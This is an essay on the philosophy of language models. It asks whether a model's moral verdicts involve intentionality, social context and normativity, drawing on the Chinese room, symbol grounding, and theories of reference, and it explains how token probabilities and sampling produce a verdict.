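# Intentionality, social context and normativity in language models, and whether functional analogues suffice to explain their moral judgements

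## The three properties and how a language model arrives at a moral verdict

A large language model is a computer system that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", it may continue with "justified" or "wrong". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) use this example in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, where they searched for the parts of such models that make one answer more likely than the other.

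When a person finishes the same sentence, listeners assume that her words concern theft, medicine and children, and that she speaks as someone in particular (a parent, a pharmacist, a friend) to someone in particular. They also assume that she is applying a standard, and that other people may hold her to it. Philosophers discuss these assumptions under the headings of intentionality, social context and normativity, and they disagree about whether any of the three holds when a language model supplies the word. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because each term has several senses. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that researchers who leave such terms undefined risk talking past one another.

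### Intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) notes that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term is medieval and comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. The philosopher Franz Brentano revived it in 1874, holding that every mental state contains something as its object. For example, judgement affirms or denies something, and love is love of something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality*, his thesis that all and only mental states have this feature shaped much of twentieth-century philosophy of mind.

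Oddly, a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and a verdict on the theft in the medicine sentence can be about something even though no real child is dying. What a thought is about also depends on how it presents its object. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, somebody can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless, even though Jones is the Mad Strangler. Similarly, a person might condemn "stealing the medicine" and excuse "getting the medicine to her in time" when both phrases describe the same act.

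The most important distinction for language models is between original and derived intentionality. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, explains it with a dog and a thermometer. When someone looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog in it, the thought means something to that person, who is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, the air temperature. But the thermometer has no grasp of temperature, and if the reading is off, it has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Its aboutness comes from the people who build and read thermometers. The thought about the dog has original intentionality (Keshet's word is "intrinsic") and the reading has derived intentionality. Pictures, signposts and written words are usually classed as derived too, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their intentionality as apparently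 derived from the minds that produce them.

Dennett and Haugeland offer a more elaborate case, a vending machine built to accept US quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. The internal state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa, and accepting a US quarter counts as an error. The machine itself is unchanged, and only the purposes of its owners and users settle which of its responses are mistakes. This looks like a pure case of derived intentionality, yet Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny that human thought has a special, original kind that machines lack. Elsewhere, Dennett appears to go further and claim that all human intentionality is derived. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that he fails to establish this for the contents of thoughts. The contrast between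 original and derived intentionality is therefore disputed, and a sceptic about models who relies on it has to defend the claim that people have the original kind.

Intentionality is easy to confuse with acting on purpose and with the handling of other people's intentions. An intention is a mental state that helps bring about an action, whereas beliefs, hopes and regrets have intentionality without being intentions. Whether a model's verdict is about theft is therefore a separate question from whether the model produced it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls beliefs about someone else's beliefs "higher-order intentionality". If the prompt adds that the thief meant to sell the medicine, the model's verdict may well shift. Such a shift would show that the model is sensitive to text about motives, but would leave open whether its own words have original aboutness.

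### Social context

In the narrowest sense, social context is the situation that a prompt describes. The thief may be the child's father or a nurse who took the medicine from another patient's bedside, and human readers judge the two differently. These relationships are between people in the story, and the model need not be part of any of them.

Social context can also mean the exchange between the model and its user. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the system prompt, a text placed before the user's words that sets the model's role and tone. A system prompt might make the model an adviser to a hospital's ethics committee, or a character in a crime novel. People in conversation also build common ground, a mutual understanding that they maintain by signalling what they have and have not understood. For example, a listener who is asked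 for "the box" when there are two will ask which one. Jurafsky and Martin report that current language models are poor at this because they tend to avoid clarifying questions and so proceed on wrong assumptions about what the user wants. A model might answer a question about stolen medicine, for instance, without asking whether the user is writing an essay or has the medicine herself.

In its widest sense, social context is membership of a community whose shared practices give words their meaning and speakers their standing. Millière and Buckner discuss a view on which a model's words can refer to things in the world if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right historical links between words and things. Standing is separate from reference and affects what happens as a result of a statement. For example, a judge's statement that a theft was wrong has consequences that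 the same statement from a passer-by would not have.

The model receives described and conversational context in the same form. The system prompt, the conversation so far and the story about the father and the pharmacy make up one string of text, and the markers that show who each part came from are also text. The sentence "the child's mother is asking" could belong to a story or be true of the person at the keyboard, depending on facts outside that string.

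### Normativity

Something is normative in the thinnest sense if people can assess it as correct or incorrect by some standard. Keshet denies that language models can be moral agents but accepts that their outputs meet this condition. A weather forecast also meets it, as does the word "wrong" at the end of the medicine sentence.

To follow a norm is to act because of it. A driver whose engine stalls at a red light conforms to traffic law but does not follow it, because the red light is not why the car stopped. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) surveys sceptics who argue, among other things, that artificial systems can behave in accordance with reasons but cannot act for them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) finds no conceptual bar to an artificial system having normative competence. Borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, it describes this competence as a capacity to form one's judgements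 and constrain one's actions in the light of a wide range of moral norms. It credits leading language models with considerable competence of this kind but allows that they may still fall short of the full capacity.

A speaker is answerable for a verdict if others can demand a justification and the speaker can defend the verdict or take it back. Philosophers describe this in terms of the commitments a speaker takes on. Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives another, and so has something to answer for, with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Someone can follow a norm without being fully answerable for breaking it. For example, a small child can follow the rule against taking other children's toys well before anyone holds her fully responsible for breaking it.

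Normativity is also tied to aboutness. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and sometimes to bees. If the response means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. A state that cannot be wrong is only an effect of its causes, so anyone who claims that a model's inner states are about something must also explain when those states are incorrect.

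### From prompt to verdict

Judgement selection is the process by which a model arrives at one moral verdict when others were available. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every token's position. The updated vector is called the hidden state. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons transform the hidden state further. By the last layer, the hidden state at "morally" can carry information from "stealing", "medicine" and "dying", and the model's answer depends on that one hidden state.

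Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic that follows. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and training has given each of them an output vector of its own. To score a candidate token, the model multiplies the entries of that token's vector w by the matching entries of the final hidden state h and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as w · h. The candidates' vectors stay the same from one prompt to the next, while h changes. The gap between the scores of "justified" and "wrong" is therefore

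(w_justified − w_wrong) · h

At this last step, the relative probability of the two words depends only on how far the hidden state h points along one fixed direction. Everything else that affects this probability does so earlier, in the computation of h.

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so the model turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax. Jurafsky and Martin give the version with a temperature T, a setting that whoever runs the model can adjust:

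p(word) = exp(score of word / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose that "justified" scores 2.1 and "wrong" scores 1.3. These numbers are invented, and the table ignores all other words.

| Temperature | Scores divided by T | Exponentials | "justified" | "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 and 2.6 | 66.7 and 13.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 2.1 and 1.3 | 8.17 and 3.67 | 69% | 31% |
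| 2 | 1.05 and 0.65 | 2.86 and 1.92 | 60% | 40% |

In a real model many other tokens also have some probability, but the ratio between the probabilities of these two depends only on the gap between their scores and the temperature T. Here the gap is 0.8, so the ratio is exp(0.8 / T), which is about 2.2 to 1 at temperature 1 and about 5 to 1 at temperature 0.5.

A decoding procedure then picks the word. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so in the example it always gives "justified". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. At temperature 1, about 31 runs in 100 would end in "wrong", although the hidden states and scores were the same in every run. Sampling is the usual method, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. The draw relies on a pseudo-random number generator, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run with the same starting state,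 model and computing conditions will repeat exactly. Those conditions are hard to hold fixed on a hosted service. For instance, how a server groups requests can shift the probabilities slightly before sampling.

"The model's verdict" can thus mean either the word it outputs or the probabilities behind that word. The content of the prompt affects the probabilities, but when the word is sampled, it also depends on a random draw. Greedy decoding obscures this difference because it outputs "justified" on every run even if that word's score leads by only 0.02, which corresponds to probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%. Different words can also express the same verdict, so Liga and colleagues add up the probabilities of 14 approving words, including "acceptable" and "right", and subtract the probabilities of 14 disapproving ones.

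### What training contributes

A model's weights, the numbers that produce the scores, come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With the invented figures for temperature 1, the penalty would be about 1.17 if the text continued with "wrong" and about 0.37 if it continued with "justified". Over billions of tokens, these adjustments move the scores towards what people have written about theft, need and property, including their disagreements.

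Jurafsky and Martin divide the next stage, post-training, into three kinds of training. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models pick the better of two responses, and further training makes the chosen one more probable. The third kind is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The preference data include moral material. In one example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt, a parent going out to a movie asks the system to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. The chosen response declines to be so dishonest, and the rejected one asks for the girl's name. The medicine case has no answer key, so the third kind of training presumably affects the model's verdict only indirectly, through habits of reasoning picked up on other problems. A lean towards "wrong" may reflect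 what most texts say, what raters preferred, or a mixture of influences that are not kept separate in the finished model.

Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a model cannot be judging anything because it merely predicts tokens. The inference overlooks post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does. Keshet, by contrast, holds that a learned, probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises how these models operate. The two positions agree about softmax and sampling but differ over what such a description leaves out. The arithmetic of the last step cannot settle that disagreement, because it does not explain how h came to point in the direction it does.

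### Reasoning written out before the answer

The most advanced models now write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Each token of this passage joins the text that the model is continuing, so the hidden state behind the final verdict reflects the reasoning as well as the prompt. The model also samples each of these tokens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of the passages focus on the child's need and end in "justified" 95% of the time, while the other 40% focus on the pharmacy's other patients and end in "justified" 20% of the time. The overall chance of "justified" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65%. In nearly every run, the probabilities at the last word strongly favour one verdict, but a single word sampled hundreds of tokens earlier may have determined which one.

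Writing out steps lets a model solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass through its layers, and it gives an analyst something to read. It is less certain that the written steps explain why the model reached its verdict. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of such steps can have surprisingly little effect on whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better after training on nonsensical ones. That evidence comes from problems with right answers, and written reasoning about moral cases could be more or less faithful. Keshet objects that the model produces this reasoning by the same token-by-token mechanism as everything else it writes. This is true, but an explanation of the verdict then has to cover the whole passage, and the scores for the last word alone would leave out most of it.

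### Analogues, and two questions about them

Much of the debate concerns functional analogues, which are states or processes inside a model that perform some of the functions of a human property, whatever else they lack. For example, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to keep track of the plural subject "keys" despite the singular noun "cabinet" in between. Researchers can use a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural, and Millière and Buckner report that erasing this information makes the model worse at matching verbs to subjects. The internal state carries information about the subject that the model uses to choose the verb, and a speaker's knowledge that the subject is plural has this function too, among others.

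A structural analogue is a pattern of relations in a model that matches a pattern of relations among human concepts or judgements. In the best-known demonstration, researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from the geometry of its internal states. When they altered the state for one square, the model's predicted move changed to fit the rules on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules, so its map of the board is less unified than it first appeared. Millière and Buckner caution that matching structure is easy to find almost anywhere and means little unless the system's success depends on it. Othello-GPT's success does depend on its map, so the map is also a functional analogue. A moral example of a structural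 analogue would be a pattern in a model's internal states that places theft near fraud and far from gift-giving, much as people's judgements do.

Such findings raise two questions. The first, about attribution, is whether a language model has intentionality, social context or normativity, and in which of the senses above. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates how people receive a system's output from the richer mental, bodily and social conditions that would justify attributing a humanlike mind to it. Fluent moral language by itself bears only on how people receive the output. The second question, about explanation, is whether functional and structural analogues are enough to analyse judgement selection, that is, to explain why the model produced "justified" rather than "wrong" and what would have reversed the result. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023)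 similarly sets aside whether models have mental states or agency and asks whether they have relations between signs and objects.

The answers need not go together, as the vending machine in Panama illustrates. The coin's physical properties and the machine's sensor fully explain why the machine accepted the coin, but explaining why this was a mistake requires mentioning the owners and the country. Someone who thinks a model selects a moral verdict in the way the machine accepts the coin can expect functional analogues to explain the selection even if models have no original intentionality. Someone who thinks a moral judgement requires the speaker to recognise a norm will reply that this explains the model's use of the word "wrong" but does not yet explain a moral judgement.

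## The view that a model's words mean only what we read into them

The vending machine in Panama accepts coins correctly or incorrectly only because people have given it a purpose. Some philosophers think that a language model's words likewise get their meaning only from people. On the strictest version, the word "wrong" at the end of the medicine sentence is a string of characters that a reader interprets as a moral verdict. The argument for this view began decades before language models, with a thought experiment about a man in a room.

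### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it badly burned and leaves angrily without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this kind could answer that he did not, even though this was not stated in the story. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that the program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories.

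Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when certain others come in, and they identify every symbol by its shape alone. People outside call the incoming papers "stories" and "questions" and call his papers "answers". Eventually nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that they concern hamburgers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

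1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a broader version of the argument. He argued that programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by their shape, whereas human minds have contents. The Chinese room is supposed to show that form alone is not enough for content. It follows that no program alone is enough for a mind. Searle concludes that a computer's apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of its programmers and users.

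The argument also covers language models, even though they have no hand-written rulebook. Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), point out that Searle's target includes connectionist systems, the family of neural networks that includes language models. In an updated version of the room, the rulebook is a printout of a model's weights, and a Chinese version of the medicine sentence comes under the door. The man looks up a vector for each token, works through the layers with pencil and paper, turns the resulting scores into probabilities and rolls dice to pick a token. He hands out the Chinese for "wrong" without knowing that anyone has asked about theft.

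According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the symbols meant. Searle adds that if turning inputs into suitable outputs were enough for understanding, it would be hard to deny that a stomach understands.

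This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing in him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several challenges to that assumption. Jack Copeland notes that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the catcher need not understand them. David Cole imagines people outside asking in Chinese what the respondent had for breakfast. The answer would not describe Searle's breakfast, and his beliefs and memories would have no part in producing it. Similarly, in the moral case, the man might think the theft justified while his arithmetic produces "wrong", so the verdict is evidently not his. This does not establish that anything else in the room is judging, but it means the man's ignorance is only weak evidence that nothing is.

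Other critics distrust the intuition because the process is so slow. At one multiplication a second, the man would need roughly 3,000 years to produce each token from a model with 100 billion weights. Paul and Patricia Churchland describe someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Steven Pinker explains that the waves are too slow for us to see as light, and that understanding might also be hard to recognise in a process this slow. The comparison weakens the intuition but gives no evidence that the room understands.

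Supporters of the robot reply argue that a computer with a camera and mechanical arms could connect the symbol for a hamburger with hamburgers. Searle replies that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, some of them from the camera, and hand out more symbols, some of which moved the arms. He could follow his rules without learning that the symbols had anything to do with a camera or arms. Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, objected that this shows only that a man shuffling papers is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world. Another kind of link might give the symbols meaning.

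As Fodor objected, even if running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, a particular computer running one might have it because of how the computer is connected to other things. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, but says an artificial one would need causal powers equal to a brain's. He doesn't specify these powers in enough detail for anyone to check whether a given computer has them.

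### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, agreed with Searle about the Chinese room and asked what would have to be added. His example is a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one meaningless string leads only to others. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but conceivable, since people decipher ancient scripts similarly, using a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks learning it this way as a first language would be impossible. A program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the first-language learner, and any meaning its symbols have is parasitic on the meanings in our heads.

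The circularity of dictionary definitions is easy to see in moral vocabulary. A dictionary might define "wrong" as "immoral", "immoral" as "contrary to morality" and "morality" as "principles of right and wrong". These entries are useful only to a reader who already knows what it is to be wronged.

Harnad thought that connecting a camera to a symbol system would not give its symbols meaning of their own, because most of the difficulty lies in picking out what the symbols refer to. He proposed that a system first form analogue copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. It would then learn which features reliably distinguish horses from everything it might confuse with them, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It could define further symbols by combining names grounded in this way. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn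 the features, and he did not count them as symbol systems. His original problem therefore does not apply directly to language models, which are neural networks.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument. As Millière and Buckner report it, they claim that models trained on text cannot learn linguistic meaning at all, because their learning environment lacks the necessary connection between language and the world. A model can learn that "medicine" often follows "prescribed" without connecting either word to anything outside the text. The argument remains the standard statement of the worry about learning from text alone, though it is now partly of historical interest, since many current models also learn from images and go through extensive post-training.

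### Literal meaning and the speaker's intentions

Bender and Koller's argument concerns language models' lack of connection to the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, focus more on intentions. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models cannot have these.

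Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita sees something in the window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If they are right, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

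The meaning of many sentences without an ambiguous word like "bat" also depends on what the speaker intends. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" could mean that Frank used the briefcase to hit the boy or that the boy had the briefcase. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If Malik is a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the comparison is with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that if a model produces one of these sentences without any relevant intention, there is no fact of the matter about what was literally said.

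They extend the point to all words, because any string of characters could mean something else under different conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about the back of a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. But Sita cannot use the sentence to talk about a car among Canadians in Toronto, whatever she intends, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

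On this account, to express a proposition, a speaker needs some beliefs about what the words mean in the language and how others are likely to take them, and some intention or desire to express it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that these attitudes can be implicit, so the account does not demand too much of a young child, who can talk without having the concept of a convention. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, so if Sita's thought about the animal explains why she utters "bat", she has the intention she needs.

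Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models inherit reference from the community whose text they learn from. They allow that reference might require an intention, but say it would have to be "lightweight". Speakers would only need a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, which many would be unable to put into words. Mandelkern and Linzen know of no clear argument that models lack this intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that it might determine which language someone is using, but not which kind of bat they mean. The implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are also lightweight, in that a speaker may be unable to report them, but they have to be specific.

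They argue that a model couldn't have specific implicit intentions partly because it first converts text into tokens, which often don't match units of meaning, and gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. But the vector is the same only when it enters the first layer. Later layers add context, so the hidden state at "bat" can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. The output token is the same in both cases, but Sita also makes the same sound whichever kind of bat she means.

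Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that vectors still admit many interpretations, however much they differ. But the same seems true of the firing patterns in Sita's brain, and they credit her with concepts because of how her internal states correspond to words and guide what she says. Whether a model has such states depends on what happens in its layers, and the way it splits up text does not settle the question.

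### Word statistics and the training objective

Titus (2024) presents the sceptical view as a claim about the best explanation of how language models behave. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, sensitivity to statistical properties explains this behaviour better than sensitivity to semantic properties does. Applied to the medicine sentence, the claim is that the model outputs "wrong" because of how words such as "stealing", "medicine" and "wrong" occur together in text, not because of what they mean.

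Hattiangadi and Schoubye support a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and give the same outputs. They infer that a model's outputs depend on statistical stand-ins for meaning.

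The test keeps the texts fixed, but in practice a change of meaning would change them. If "stealing" meant giving presents in English\*, its speakers would presumably write about "stealing" with approval, and a model trained on their writing would learn different weights. The texts could stay the same only if the speakers also had different values or lived in a different world. The thought experiment shows that meaning affects a text-trained model only through its effects on text. What people mean by "stealing" could still largely explain the word's statistics.

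If Titus is right that word statistics are enough to explain why a model outputs "wrong", then explaining that selection doesn't require attributing original intentionality to the model. Likewise, the rulebook in the Chinese room accounts for every symbol the man hands out, and Searle objects only to the further claim that someone who follows it thereby understands Chinese. A sceptic about meaning in models can therefore accept that a model's workings fully explain which judgements it selects.

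Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have would be about correlations between tokens. This argument is open to Millière and Buckner's charge of the redescription fallacy, which is to neglect post-training and mistake the training objective for a full description of the system.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe later training as more prediction of likely sequences. That description fits instruction tuning better than preference training, which favours the response that raters chose even when another was initially more probable. Alex Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) illustrate the other mistake with an analogy to natural selection. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but a person doing long division is thinking about numbers. Similarly, a network trained only on next-word prediction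 may learn to translate, and we cannot tell from the objective how it does so.

The charge rules out one quick argument for the sceptical conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Millière and Buckner recommend studying the trained model through controlled tests of its behaviour and interventions on its internal states. The charge also doesn't affect Searle's argument, which doesn't rely on any particular training objective. If no program is enough for intentionality, it makes no difference whether the program learned to predict words or to satisfy raters.

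Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2025) reach a narrower sceptical conclusion. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, a model could at best draw conclusions about bananas from premises about the statistics of the word "bananas", and such reasoning would be too irrational to count as thought about bananas. Models might still think, but only about words, and a model's verdict on the theft would then at most concern the word "stealing". The argument assumes that a model's internal states carry information only about language, which is the point in dispute.

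### What images and action would add

Bender and Koller's argument about text-only systems does not cover models that also learn from photographs or control a robot. These models also come closer to what Harnad wanted. A network that learns to pick out medicine bottles in photographs, under changing light and from different angles, does part of what his learned feature detectors were meant to do.

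Searle would be unmoved, for the reason he gave against the robot reply, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a similar reason. The kind of network used for language can also process images, amino acid sequences or recordings of brain activity, and in each case it operates on vectors that do not indicate what sort of data they came from. If this is a good reason to deny that text gives a model any information about bats, it is also a good reason to deny that pictures of bats do. Millière and Buckner report a different view, that a system's learning history determines what its states represent, so images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient.

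Moral words raise an additional problem. A camera can show the pharmacy, the bottle and the hand that takes it, but "wrong" does not name any visible part of the scene. On Harnad's scheme, "wrong" would have to be defined through words grounded in the senses, and philosophers have long disputed whether any such definition is possible. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) point out that "justice" is meaningful although it lacks a clear referent in the world. They suggest instead that such words get their meaning from their place in a web of related concepts, which a model could learn from text.

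Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this proposal even for "and", the kind of word it fits best. Someone who uses "and" correctly infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B". An electrical circuit that lets current through only when two switches are closed has the same structure, yet it is not about conjunction. A pattern of relations therefore does not determine what the pattern is about. This argument is persuasive for a pattern that simple. But "wrong" is connected to theft, blame, apology, excuses, punishment and thousands of other notions, so far fewer things could share its structure. It is unclear whether that would narrow the possible interpretations to one.

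### The reader's verdict

If models' outputs have no meaning, it is puzzling that they seem meaningful and that people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam in which an ant crawling in the sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of an English sentence. Someone who sees the trail automatically reads it as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that rests on such a pretence "ersatz meaning", and they think the outputs of language models have only this kind.

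On this view, the model makes no judgement when it ends the medicine sentence with "wrong". The reader supplies the proposition that stealing the medicine is morally wrong, then accepts or rejects it. She also supplies details that the word leaves open, much as "tall" leaves open a comparison class. A pharmacist may take "wrong" to mean wrong whatever the circumstances, and a parent may take it to mean regrettable but forgivable. Neither has misunderstood the model, because it didn't mean anything by the word.

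Oddly, on this view, a model that outputs "justified" on one run and "wrong" on the next has not contradicted itself, because it asserted nothing either time. The same applies to what a model writes about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange in which ChatGPT first wrote that it understood English and later that it lacked genuine comprehension. A sceptic cannot cite the later statement as an admission, because on the strict view it is as meaningless as the earlier one.

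The pretence can still be useful. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model outputs a sentence about bats, she gains a true belief by reading "bat" as the animal, and she can confirm it in an encyclopaedia. She has no reference work for checking the model's verdict about the stolen medicine. She can compare the verdict with her own judgement and other people's, but a model trained on human writing and ratings may match those judgements for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right.

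The comparison with the ant also does not explain why language models routinely produce relevant replies. An ant's trail almost never forms a sentence, let alone a relevant reply to a question that someone has just asked. The reader's pretence explains why she finds meaning in a model's reply, but not why the words suit her question so well. That explanation has to come from the model and its training, including the large body of text by people who did mean something by "wrong".

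## The view that models inherit meaning or acquire it in training

Language models learned the word "wrong" from people who meant something by it. Several philosophers argue that this history, or some other feature of how models learn, gives a model's words or internal states content that does not depend on how a reader interprets them. They have proposed three sources of this content, each of which would require something different of a model.

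| Source of content | How it works | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | A word refers to whatever its history in a community connects it to | A suitable link to that community |
| Selection | An internal state is about whatever learning selected it to track | Training that rewarded tracking something beyond text |
| Conceptual role | A concept gets its content from its connections with other concepts, perception and action | Internal states connected in the same pattern |

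Inheritance concerns the words a model outputs, whereas selection mainly concerns its internal states. A model's words could therefore refer to theft even if none of its internal states is about theft.

### Inheriting a name

According to a once-popular theory, a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam challenged this theory in the 1970s. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the challenge with the example of Luke, a logic student whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from one sentence he has read: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so if Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fit Luke's beliefs, he would instead be saying something true about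 Gödel.

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people used it for. Putnam also noted that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to experts who can. Theories of this kind are called externalist because they make reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

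A model that has learned from the same sentence about Peano can output it too. Like Luke, the model has no experience of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the usual objection, that a model receives only strings of symbols, is too hasty. The strings have histories of use that may fix what the model's words refer to, even if the model has no access to those histories.

They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brain activity. If Izzy learned to write fluent messages, most people would presumably say that he had joined our linguistic community and could refer to Peano. The case supports the claim that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model can join a community, because Izzy is a human who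 wants things, as his message "Get me out of here!" shows.

Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial issue is whether models belong to a linguistic community, which they do not claim to settle. They count a model's ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it belongs. They also consider whether members must be able to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". If so, models should have little difficulty, because they learn connections between words best. Baggio and Murphy have replied in defence of internalism, the view that meaning is inside speakers' minds.

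### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke added to his account the condition that a speaker borrows a name's reference only if she intends to use the name for the same person her source used it for. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. This condition is a problem for models if they have no intentions.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, points out that the condition has several readings. It might require speakers to intend to refer to a particular person, or only to whoever other people use the name for. On a weaker reading, speakers only need to have no intention of using the name differently, so a system without any intentions would meet the condition automatically. Interpreters of Kripke also disagree about whether speakers need the intention only when they learn the name or every time they use it.

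Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that they can refer anyway. The intention is meant to keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. Koch argues that a model's design does this, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts do. Koch extends the argument from names to kind terms, which would presumably cover "medicine" and perhaps "theft".

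Wheeler (2025) argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that this view misdescribes training, which uses sentences only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. The comparison seems to understate what training extracts. The count of "and" could be the same whatever the books were about, but what a model learns about "Peano" depends on what people have written about Peano, which depends partly on Peano himself. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, but these add little to published accounts of training.

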